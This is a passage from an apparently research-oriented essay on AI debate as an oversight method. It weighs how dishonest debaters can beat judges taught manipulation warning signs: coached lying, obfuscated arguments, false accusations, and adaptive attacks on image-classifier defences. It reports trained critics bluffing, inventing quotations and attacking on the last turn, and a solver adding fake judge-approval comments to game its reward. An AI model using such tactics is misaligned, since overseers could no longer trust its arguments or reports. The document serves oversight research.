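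Two experiments with children and undergraduates followed. The earlier, *Will the truth come out?* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2002), found that truth tellers scored higher than liars only when the liars did not know the criteria. The later, *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, used nearly the same procedure with 180 participants. The truth tellers played Connect 4 with an experimenter while someone came in and wiped a blackboard. The liars saw none of this and had to pretend it had happened. Everyone was told that giving plenty of detail would help an interviewer believe them.

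About half of them also had less than ten minutes of coaching in the criteria. The experimenter told the liars to quote what people had said, make up something unexpected, such as dropping game pieces on the floor, and admit forgetting small things. They could also correct themselves as they went along. The truth tellers had similar coaching but described what had really happened.

Without the extra coaching, truth tellers averaged 6.50 out of 15 on the CBCA scale and liars 5.80, a significant difference. With it, there was no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a direct test of whether coaching changed the gap between truth tellers and liars found no significant effect. The youngest children, aged six to eight, had a simpler version of the coaching and didn't benefit from it.

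The researchers also scored the statements with Reality Monitoring, a method nobody had coached the participants in. It looks for sights, sounds, places and times, which are more common in real memories, and for signs of reasoning, which are more common in invented ones. On its five-point scale, truth tellers scored 3.95 and liars 2.65 without the extra coaching, compared with 3.60 and 2.95 with it. The uncoached signs still separated truth tellers from liars, but the gap halved from 1.30 to 0.65, a significant change.

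So a judge might gain something by keeping a few signs off the published list, though coaching on the published signs can affect the others too. Someone coached to quote speech and describe people will also add sounds and sights to their story. The liars in these experiments had a single interview and no chance to learn from a verdict, so the results probably understate what a debater could do after thousands of attempts.

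### A judge without the evidence

Misleading arguments can get past a judge even when nobody has adapted them to her. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) found this in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* while checking a setup for later experiments with people. They invented a research project in which a tool for catching AI models that deliberately underperform had produced disappointing results. The question was whether the tool was fundamentally flawed or the project's researchers had made a mistake in their method. The project's logs, reports and notes supported a mistake in the method, though some seemed at first to suggest that the tool was flawed.

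One AI system, the aligned actor, argued for the correct answer. Three misaligned actors, each more aggressive than the last, argued for the wrong one. A judge that wasn't told which actor had written a response rated it for manipulation from 0 to 100. The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played all the actors and the judge. Each score is an average over 20 responses.

| Actor | Judge knew the answer | Judge had only the source material | Judge had neither |
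|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 5 | 29 | 41 |
| Misaligned, subtle | 48 | 37 | 24 |
| Misaligned, moderate | 59 | 56 | 26 |
| Misaligned, aggressive | 64 | 63 | 31 |

Without the source material, the judge rated the aligned actor as the most manipulative of the four actors. With it, the judge ranked all four correctly, but the subtle actor scored only 8 points higher than the aligned one.

The judge was looking for signs such as misleading framing and missing facts, but a reader who doesn't know the facts can't tell when one is missing. It is less clear why the aligned actor scored so high. It argued that the answer was almost certainly a mistake in the method, and a judge who can't check that claim may see such confidence as bias.

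This test used only one question and an AI judge, and Levy and colleagues noticed that detection rates varied between runs. The actors also had no opponent, whereas in a debate the other side could quote the logs.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent can help against several tactics that leave no obvious sign in the text. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe changes to the rules of debate that deal with some of these tactics without relying on the judge to spot the trick herself. If a debater makes a string of true claims that mislead when taken together, as the dishonest debater did about the footbridge, the opponent can challenge the overall inference as well as the individual claims. If a debater says something ambiguous, the opponent can question a copy of that debater saved at the moment it spoke. The copy doesn't know how the debate went on, so it can't choose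 whichever meaning has since become convenient.

They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Both may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong. If one of a thousand steps is false and the judge can check ten at random, she will find it 1% of the time.

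Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A computer test can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its prime factors. The honest debater gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater that could always tell which one could use that ability to factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof contains a mistake that it can't find either.

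A judge might learn to distrust this trick, since the two arguments look different. Human debaters built arguments about physics that were harder to tell apart. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, then does this many more times. If the answer is wrong, many of these claims will be false, and the debater can use them to defend it.

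The debater does not have to know which claims in its argument are false, so a judge cannot catch it hiding a particular lie. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying, but they did not measure how often the arguments would fool judges who had been taught the warning signs.

Honest arguments can also show the obvious warning sign, a long, complicated structure that collapses if any one step fails. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each when mapped out, with less than half of the argument filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. Teaching judges to distrust long chains of reasoning would therefore count against these honest arguments too.

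### Making the prover find the error

A newer form of debate removes the advantage of hiding a flaw from everyone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

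Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, if she correctly names the direction of the error. In the older recursive debates, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument, but here Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, so Bob wins if neither of them can find one.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice earns very little, because she will probably pick a true claim, which leaves Bob off by only 10 points, and by about 1 point if she tries the same thing in the next round.

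Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and still be sure that Alice's conclusion is false, because he can be certain that exactly one claim is false without knowing which. This is also the method's weakness. If Alice is honest and all ten claims are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities and reject her correct conclusion while being only 10 percentage points off on each claim.

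The protocol makes up for this by increasing the rewards in later rounds, but it works best when the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each claim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. A chain of 100 claims that must all be true has $\rho = 100$, so 1% doubt about each could overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

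The paper proves that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every claim that comes up and has a stable argument. It also proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if she obfuscates, without needing vastly more computation than she does. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

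If the only efficient arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them. Bob's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each round. Five claims already give a factor of about 33,000, so Alice can split her argument into only a few claims per round. The proof also assumes that the judge decides the last small claim correctly. A judge swayed by style could still get that claim wrong, though it is a far simpler question.

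It isn't yet clear whether AI systems will learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to argue about long reading passages, with larger models checking the final claims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and training barely changed it. In a sample debate from a slightly larger model, the prover's claims drifted from the original question, and most of the estimator's probabilities were near 50%.

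Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative strategies. Their results support the second claim better than the first, because the prover hardly changed and so did not learn to exploit much. They also kept the debates short and did not measure obfuscation, and they say their results do not refute the protocol. The experiment shows that small models can fail to learn the game at all, but not whether a capable prover could still win with an obfuscated argument.

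## Can a dishonest debater pin the signs on an honest opponent?

A dishonest debater that learns to write plainly removes the evidence against itself. It can also use the judge's training against an honest opponent by claiming that the opponent's argument shows the warning signs.

Nobody has tested this on judges who were taught the warning signs. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 experiments that trained AI critics against AI judges that hadn't been taught the signs. The rest comes from people judging cheats, news articles and politicians.

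### What the accusation does

In the footbridge debate, the councillor might have read past the word "fracture-critical". When the dishonest debater says its opponent is hiding behind jargon, she goes back and finds the word. She is now looking for faults in the honest argument's style and has stopped asking whether anyone inspected the rods.

The accusation also changes how the judge interprets the technical word. An engineer uses it because it is the name for that kind of part, but the accuser says its opponent used it to confuse her. The dishonest debater doesn't have to persuade her that jargon is suspicious, because her course already taught her that.

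An accuser can do the same with almost any feature. It can call a hedge evasive and a firm claim overconfident, or call a long answer padding and a short one an attempt to hide something. This gets easier as the judge's list of signs grows. If a course teaches ten signs, and each appears independently in 20% of honest arguments, then 89% of honest arguments will show at least one.

Answering an accusation also takes more words than making one. "My opponent is hiding behind jargon" is six words. A decent reply might take forty, because it would explain what the term means and why engineers use it, and point out that the July photograph shows the crack whatever anyone calls the rod. If each side has 100 words left, the accuser can make three such accusations in about 18 words, and the honest debater cannot answer them all even if it says nothing else.

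Some judges may need little persuading. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, people reported bias in nearly half of the debates that contained no manipulation.

### How accusations change the judge's accuracy

The jargon formula can include accusations. As before, the judge rules against a debater who seems manipulative when the other does not, and otherwise tosses a coin. But a debater can now seem manipulative either by using jargon or because an accusation sticks. Suppose accusations stick to a share $a$ of the honest debaters who use no jargon, and to a share $b$ of the liars who use none. The judge then acts on the rates

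$$H' = H + a(1-H), \qquad L' = L + b(1-L)$$

and her accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{L' - H'}{2}$$

Once the liar has learned to write plainly, $L$ is 0.05, $H$ is 0.20 and the judge is right 42.5% of the time. If the liar also persuades the judge to count jargon against 30% of the honest debaters who use none, $H'$ is $0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.44$, and her accuracy falls to 30.5%. The liar then wins nearly 70% of debates, though its case for the false answer is no stronger.

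Honest debaters can make accusations too. They cannot truthfully complain about jargon in an argument that has none, but they can point out that the liar left out a crucial fact, for example that the inspectors never looked at the rods. The judge may count the omission against the liar just as she would count jargon. If she accepts such accusations against half of the liars who write plainly, $L'$ is 0.525 and her accuracy recovers to about 54%.

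| Accusations that stick | Liar seems manipulative | Honest debater seems manipulative | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
| 30% against honest debaters | 5% | 44% | 30.5% |
| 30% against both | 33.5% | 44% | 44.8% |
| 30% against honest debaters, 50% against liars | 52.5% | 44% | 54.3% |

Accusations raise the judge's accuracy when

$$b(1-L) > a(1-H)$$

The left side is the share of debates in which an accusation makes a plain-writing liar seem manipulative, and the right side is the same share for plain-writing honest debaters. At the rates in the table, the condition holds whenever $b$ is more than about 0.84 times $a$. Accusations can therefore help even if they succeed slightly less often against liars, because more liars than honest debaters write plainly.

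This is a low bar, since the judge only has to do better than 42.5%. If she accepts 30% of the accusations against honest debaters, she must accept more than 41% of the accusations honest debaters make to do better than a coin toss.

Before liars adapt, the condition for accusations to help the judge is much stricter. With $L$ at 0.60 and $H$ at 0.20, she has to believe accusations against plain-writing liars more than twice as often as those against plain-writing honest debaters. If she believes 30% of accusations whoever makes them, her accuracy drops from 70% to 64%. A judge who cannot tell true accusations from false ones would therefore do better at this stage to ignore them all.

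The formula assumes that making an accusation carries no penalty. If a judge caught a false accusation and held it against the accuser, $L'$ would rise. Rules that penalise false accusations rely on this effect.

### Critics that learned to condemn everything

In one of the 2026 experiments, researchers trained the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate itself on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics questions. A solver proposed an answer, a critic attacked it, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept it. In a longer version, the solver could reply, and then the critic had the last word.

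The critic learned to condemn proposals whether or not they deserved it. It repeatedly told the judge, in strongly emotive language, that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers blamed their own rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting proposals rejected and always let it speak last.

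After about 50 steps of training on the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The researchers also tried Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge. Even though it could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, it too began to reject more correct proposals, but more slowly and less often.

The solver kept improving even though the weaker judge rejected so much correct work, because a solver's training depends on how much better correct answers do than wrong ones. It gave more correct answers than a solver trained without a critic, though fewer than one trained on the true answers.

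Suppose 80% of proposals are correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 76% of the time. Now suppose a critic's accusations turn three quarters of all acceptances into rejections. The judge then accepts only 20% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are right 34% of the time. But a correct proposal is still twice as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers.

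This stops working if the judge believes accusations more often when the answer is correct. If the critic overturned 90% of the acceptances of correct proposals and 75% of the acceptances of wrong ones, the judge would accept 8% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones, and training would favour wrong answers. That may be unlikely in competition mathematics, but it seems more likely when the correct answer needs technical terms and a long explanation, and the judge has learned to distrust both.

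The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the solver working alone. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the debating model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The judge had no list of warning signs. A judge taught to distrust emotive language might have resisted this critic's early attacks, but training would then have rewarded the critic for making calmer accusations.

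### When the judge can check the charge

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results from a similar game, with a more capable model and harder problems. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic on questions like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that the researchers kept frozen. The judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below that and soon rose above it.

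The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic could reason privately at any length, but the researchers limited the critic's visible reply to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The rewards in these debates did not depend on the true answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

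A solver that faced the judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on held-out problems. Debate with a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and training directly on the true answers raised it to 77.3%. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between facing the judge alone and training on the true answers, but the gain was only about two percentage points.

The results after the peak matter more. The solver without a critic learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments written as if by the judge or an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful because developers without true answers would not know when to stop training.

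The researchers also tracked the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and around 0 for guesses. It fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. The coefficient counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it would have fallen if the critic had got many correct answers rejected. False accusations therefore do not always dominate when critics train against a frozen judge.

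This was not because the critic was honest. In most runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned no reward. Critics with those instructions behaved just like critics told to make the strongest case against the solution. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but they also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The complaints about ambiguities rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

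In one debate, the solver correctly found the values of $x$ that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence, where each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, and ruled out $x = 1$. The critic claimed that ruling out $x = 1$ was a decisive error that contradicted the solver's own reasoning. The judge was able to check this accusation by calculating the terms for $x = 1$, which are 0, 1 and 2/3. No multiple of 0 gives 1, so the judge ruled for the solver.

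The judge's instructions may have helped. They told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to treat the critique with caution, because critics are told to find flaws even in correct solutions. This is the closest either experiment came to teaching a judge the warning signs, but it is a general warning about the critic's motives and lists no signs. The researchers did not run the same debates without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

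In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Even with limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The limits also leave honest critics less room to explain a subtle error.

### When the judge cannot check it

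A human judge of a very capable system would often be unable to work out the answer alone. To imitate this, Brown-Cohen and Kenton switched off their judge's private reasoning and kept its visible answer under 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the debaters told it.

The critic responded by bluffing. It attributed invented quotations to the solver or claimed that the solver had misread the question, often in bold type and capitals. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable than those of the standard judge facing the same kind of critic.

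The judge could have caught these lies without knowing any mathematics, by checking whether the quotations appeared in the solution it had been given. A judge that doesn't check quotations seems unlikely to work out whether a debater is using a technical term to explain or to confuse.

The researchers then gave the solver a turn to reply. The judge went back to discussing the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. An extra turn had made no difference with the standard judge, because its verdicts were already reliable.

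In one of these debates, the critic had no error to report but asked the judge to look closely at the solver's derivative of $\ln t / t$, without naming a problem. The solver answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and that the critic had misrepresented its argument. The judge accepted the solution, which shows that a vague accusation can easily fail when the solver gets to answer it.

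The repair was only partial. The weakened judge's verdicts started out less accurate than the standard judge's and got worse at about the same rate. The solver's replies also got worse as arguments. It learned to use bold type and capitals and to accuse the critic. Training rewards whatever defence works on the judge, so an honest debater may end up sounding much like a dishonest one.

The researchers also told a critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors in correct arithmetic, and the judge believed many of them. Yet the solver improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic, as in the experiment with MATH.

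Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this makes a lying critic tolerable. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the client's guilt. After training, developers discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer, so the lies do little harm if they push the solver towards correct answers that are easy to defend. Their position is reasonable for training, provided judges don't believe accusations against correct answers more readily than those against incorrect ones. But it doesn't help the councillor, who needs a correct verdict on her bridge.

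### How people respond to false accusations

Psychologists have studied the tactic of accusing others of one's own misdeeds, which they call projection. Rucker and Pratkanis, in *Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic* (2001), traced the idea to an analysis of Nazi propaganda and tested whether it works. In one experiment, a player secretly working for the researchers cheated in a game and accused another player of cheating after each round. The others thought he was less likely to be the cheater than when he accused nobody.

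UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001), a press release about the research, reports that in all four experiments people cleared the accuser and blamed the target. They did so even when they had reason to doubt the accuser's motives, when there was evidence of his guilt, or when he made the accusation only after the misdeed was discovered. The accusations also worked on people who had expected them to backfire.

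These results suggest that by accusing its opponent, a dishonest debater might make the opponent look worse and itself look better. But the people in the experiments were judging conduct, whereas a debate judge has to answer a question and can at least sometimes find evidence that settles it.

Anthony Pratkanis, one of the researchers, advises people to ask what an accuser has to gain, what the evidence is, and what the other side would say. In a debate, asking about motives doesn't help much, because either debater would gain from a successful accusation. Asking for evidence is more useful, if the judge can understand the answer.

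Research on misinformation gives a better idea of the size of the effect. A false warning can lead people to discard accurate information, which psychologists call the "tainted truth" effect. In an online experiment in 2017, 434 American adults watched a four-minute video of three members of Congress giving speeches. They then read a news article that described the speeches vaguely, accurately or with some details changed. Half next saw a warning that some of the article was inaccurate. Finally, everyone answered 20 questions about the video.

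Without a warning, people who had read the accurate article got about 75% of the answers right, compared with 59% for those who had read the vague one. A false warning about the accurate article cut its readers' score to about 69%. Scores fell by 8.4 percentage points on the nine questions whose answers were the same in the accurate and altered articles, and by 4.9 points on the other eleven, though the smaller drop could be chance. Readers given the false warning also said that none of the possible answers was right 15% of the time, up from 7% without it.

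True warnings were only partly effective. People who had read the altered article and then saw the warning chose the false details 25% of the time, compared with 33% without it. They chose correct answers 52% of the time, up from 46%, but this change just missed statistical significance. A true warning did about as much good as a false one did harm. If accusations in a debate worked the same way, they would help the judge only when true ones were more common or more convincing than false ones.

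The comparison is rough because the experiment tested memory, and the warning came from the researchers, whom people had little reason to distrust. A judge should be more sceptical of a warning from a debater's opponent. But the experiment's warning was a single vague sentence, whereas a dishonest debater could point to a particular word and name the sign it matches.

Politicians use a similar trick when they dismiss a true story about themselves as fake, and the benefit they get is called the "liar's dividend". Five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults tested it using real scandals involving four politicians. People who read a report of a scandal supported the politician more if he called the story misinformation than if he apologised or said nothing. A simple denial worked about as well, so it is unclear how much calling the story misinformation added.

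Video was harder to dismiss. When people had watched footage of the scandal, claims that it was fake generally failed, although one version worked in one experiment. In another experiment, a fact-check could remove the benefit of making such a claim. This helps honest debaters who can show the judge something as plain as a photograph of a cracked rod, but it helps less when the evidence is a long argument in words the judge barely understands.

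People who heard a politician call a story fake supported him more, but they did not consistently believe the scandal any less. A debate judge might likewise reward a confident counter-attack without changing her mind about the facts. Experimenters could test for this by asking judges which answer is true and, separately, which side argued better. Party loyalty may explain some of the politicians' success, and it has no obvious counterpart in a debate about a bridge.

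### Can the honest debater answer back?

Supporters of debate can reply that a false accusation is itself a lie, which an honest opponent can expose. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, as Irving and colleagues hope, falsely accusing an honest debater should be a bad strategy. The solver's replies to the bluffing critic give this argument some support.

An honest debater can rebut a false accusation most easily when the judge can check it. If the critic invents a quotation, the honest debater can tell the judge to search for it, and the judge will find nothing. Accusations based on warning signs are harder to rebut because the sign is often there. The honest debater has to admit that it wrote "fracture-critical" and then argue about why, and nothing in the transcript proves a motive. A course on warning signs could therefore lead to false accusations that are harder to refute than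 the crude bluffs in the mathematics debates.

The honest debater may do better not to argue about its motives. It could drop the technical term, say that nothing else holds up the deck if this rod snaps, and ask its opponent whether anyone inspected the rod. This brings the councillor back to the question she has to decide. But it takes another turn, and some technical arguments can't be made in plain words.

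Knowing the truth does not make a debater good at persuading a judge of it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested this by training a critic with the true answers against a solver that did not change. The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when rewarded for judging them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. An honest debater could face the same difficulty after an accusation has turned the judge against it.

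Rebuttal alone also cannot undo the harm that evasion has already done. In the jargon example, rebutting half of the false accusations the judge would have believed raises her accuracy from 30.5% to 36.5%. Rebutting all of them raises it only to 42.5%, its level before either debater made accusations. To raise it further, the honest debater has to convince the judge of its own accusations or persuade her to count the false ones against the dishonest debater. If it exposed half of the false accusations she would have believed, and she treated each exposed accuser as manipulative, her accuracy would be about 42%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

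## Does this repeat the failure of adversarial training in machine learning?

Teaching judges warning signs prepares them for manipulations that are already known. Engineers have tried to protect image classifiers in much the same way for more than a decade, and attackers have beaten most of their defences. This evidence is indirect, because none of the work involves debates or taught judges. But researchers have measured how well defences built on known attacks hold up when an opponent tries to beat them, and nobody has done this for taught judges.

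The name "adversarial training" covers both a method that failed, which trains against fixed attacks, and the method that has held up best, which updates the attacks as the defence improves.

### How small changes fool an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that gives an image a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that the network mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly.

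Attackers find these alterations by calculation. The network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, depends on the value of every pixel. Anyone with a copy of the network can work out whether making a particular pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the loss. The simplest attack does this once and moves every value by the largest permitted amount, $\varepsilon$, in the harmful direction:

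$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss})$$

Here $\nabla_x \text{loss}$, the gradient, measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases, and "sign" keeps only the direction. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the directions after each one. If a step takes a pixel value past the limit, the attack moves it back to the limit.

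Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 values. If changing each value raised the score of a wrong label by 0.001, changing them all would raise it by about 3.

Ordinary neural networks have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), a single-step attack cut a network's accuracy at reading handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, includes an undefended one for comparison. That classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, falls from 94.78% to 0% under attack.

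### Training on old attacks and on new ones

The obvious remedy is to train the network on altered images with their correct labels. An engineer could prepare $k$ alterations of each image beforehand, $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$, and train the network to do well on them on average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta_i),\, y)\right]$$

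This is fixed-attack training. Mądry and colleagues train the network against the worst alteration an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The symbols mean the same in both formulas:

- $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and $f_\theta$ is the network with those numbers.
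- $\delta$ is an alteration, which the attacker adds to the image.
- $\Delta$ is the set of alterations the attacker may use, for example all those that change no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels.

The inner $\max$ represents the attacker, who looks for the alteration that does the most damage. The outer $\min$ represents the defender, who adjusts the network to make that damage as small as possible. The worst alteration depends on $\theta$, so the engineer has to search for it again each time training changes the network.

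The difference between average and maximum error matters for a judge too. Suppose a judge has learned ten manipulative techniques that each still fool her 10% of the time, and an eleventh that she has never met fools her 70% of the time. A tester who uses all eleven equally often will measure an error rate of about 15%, but a debater that has discovered the eleventh will use it in every debate and fool her 70% of the time.

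A network with a very small loss in the second formula is safe from every alteration in $\Delta$, including those nobody has thought of. In practice, the search for the worst alteration is only approximate and the loss stays well above zero. This training gave Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network substantial but far from complete protection. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% of images under their strongest attack.

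The choice of training attack was critical. Networks trained on large single-step alterations learned to handle those but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. The single-step method produces such a narrow range of alterations that a network can learn their peculiarities.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested a large network that had trained on single-step attacks. It mislabelled 26.6% of images when they calculated the attack on the network itself, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary network of the same design. Its error rate rose to 36.3% on images altered to fool a different, undefended network, even though a borrowed attack should be weaker than a tailor-made one. Training had distorted the gradients near each image, so the single-step calculation gave poor directions for altering it. The network had partly learned to weaken the attacks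 used to train it, which the researchers compare to reward hacking, where a system scores well by means its designers did not intend.

Their remedy was to train on alterations made for other networks. Because those networks stayed fixed, the network being trained could no longer weaken the attacks. This is the closest thing in the image research to a course that teaches judges from a list. One network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers could not see inside it. The researchers also proved, under some assumptions, that such training limits the errors a future attacker can cause, provided the attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the ones in training. But Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with full access to such a network can still reliably fool it.

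### Defences that passed their own tests

Other engineers tried to detect altered images instead of labelling them correctly. Their detectors looked for properties that seemed to separate altered images from natural ones, much as a taught judge looks for jargon. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of these detectors and bypassed them all. Earlier attacks often had these properties, but an attack could work without them.

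Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven had obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid or scrambled the calculation an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. A defence can do this by cleaning up the image before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient. The attack then fails because the attacker cannot calculate which changes to make, although images that would fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues got past such cleaning steps by calculating the changes as if cleaning left the image unchanged, which was nearly true. They beat six of the seven defences completely, leaving each with 9% accuracy or less, and beat the seventh in part. The min-max training of Mądry and colleagues did not depend on obfuscation and kept an accuracy of 47%.

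A judge could look robust for the same bad reason. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspected that their AI judge's verdicts were too erratic for one critic to learn from. A debater that cannot tell which arguments work may miss a winning lie that another debater with a better search method might find.

After this, researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, beat all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, usually with simpler attacks than the original researchers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The equivalent mistake in debate would be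 to test a revised list of warning signs on the arguments that had beaten the old list.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needed its own attack. This was already less true by early 2025. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues had AI agents attack published defences without help. One agent broke 13% of them, and a stronger model broke 21%. A debater that trains against a judge also adapts to her automatically.

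The same thing has happened with text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 language-model defences that had looked strong on fixed tests.

### How robust are image classifiers now?

Adversarial training with fresh attacks has improved a good deal since 2017, but the problem remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of 186 defended networks from the RobustBench ranking. The table shows the most robust network on each of three benchmarks, with the best undefended network for comparison. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has many more photographs at full size. Attackers could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 on the first two benchmarks in the table and 4 out of 255 on ImageNet.

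| Benchmark | Best undefended network, unaltered images | Most robust network, unaltered images | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original network from Mądry and colleagues is 44% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the ranking's standard attacks. Robust accuracy has therefore risen by about 31 points. The scores in the table were still the ranking's best in July 2026, because its newest networks date from 2024. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100 for a network that uses randomness and no adversarial training. Those scores come from a version of the attacks adapted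 to randomised networks, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

Perfect scores may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that current methods will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10 however much computing power engineers use. In a small study with human participants, roughly 10% of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels, so some of the errors the benchmark counts are due to damaged images.

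Robustness also tends to come with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel found that defended networks were, on average, 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended networks of exactly the same design, depending on the benchmark. Similarly, players of *Bad News* lost trust in true tweets.

### Is detecting manipulation easier than judging the truth?

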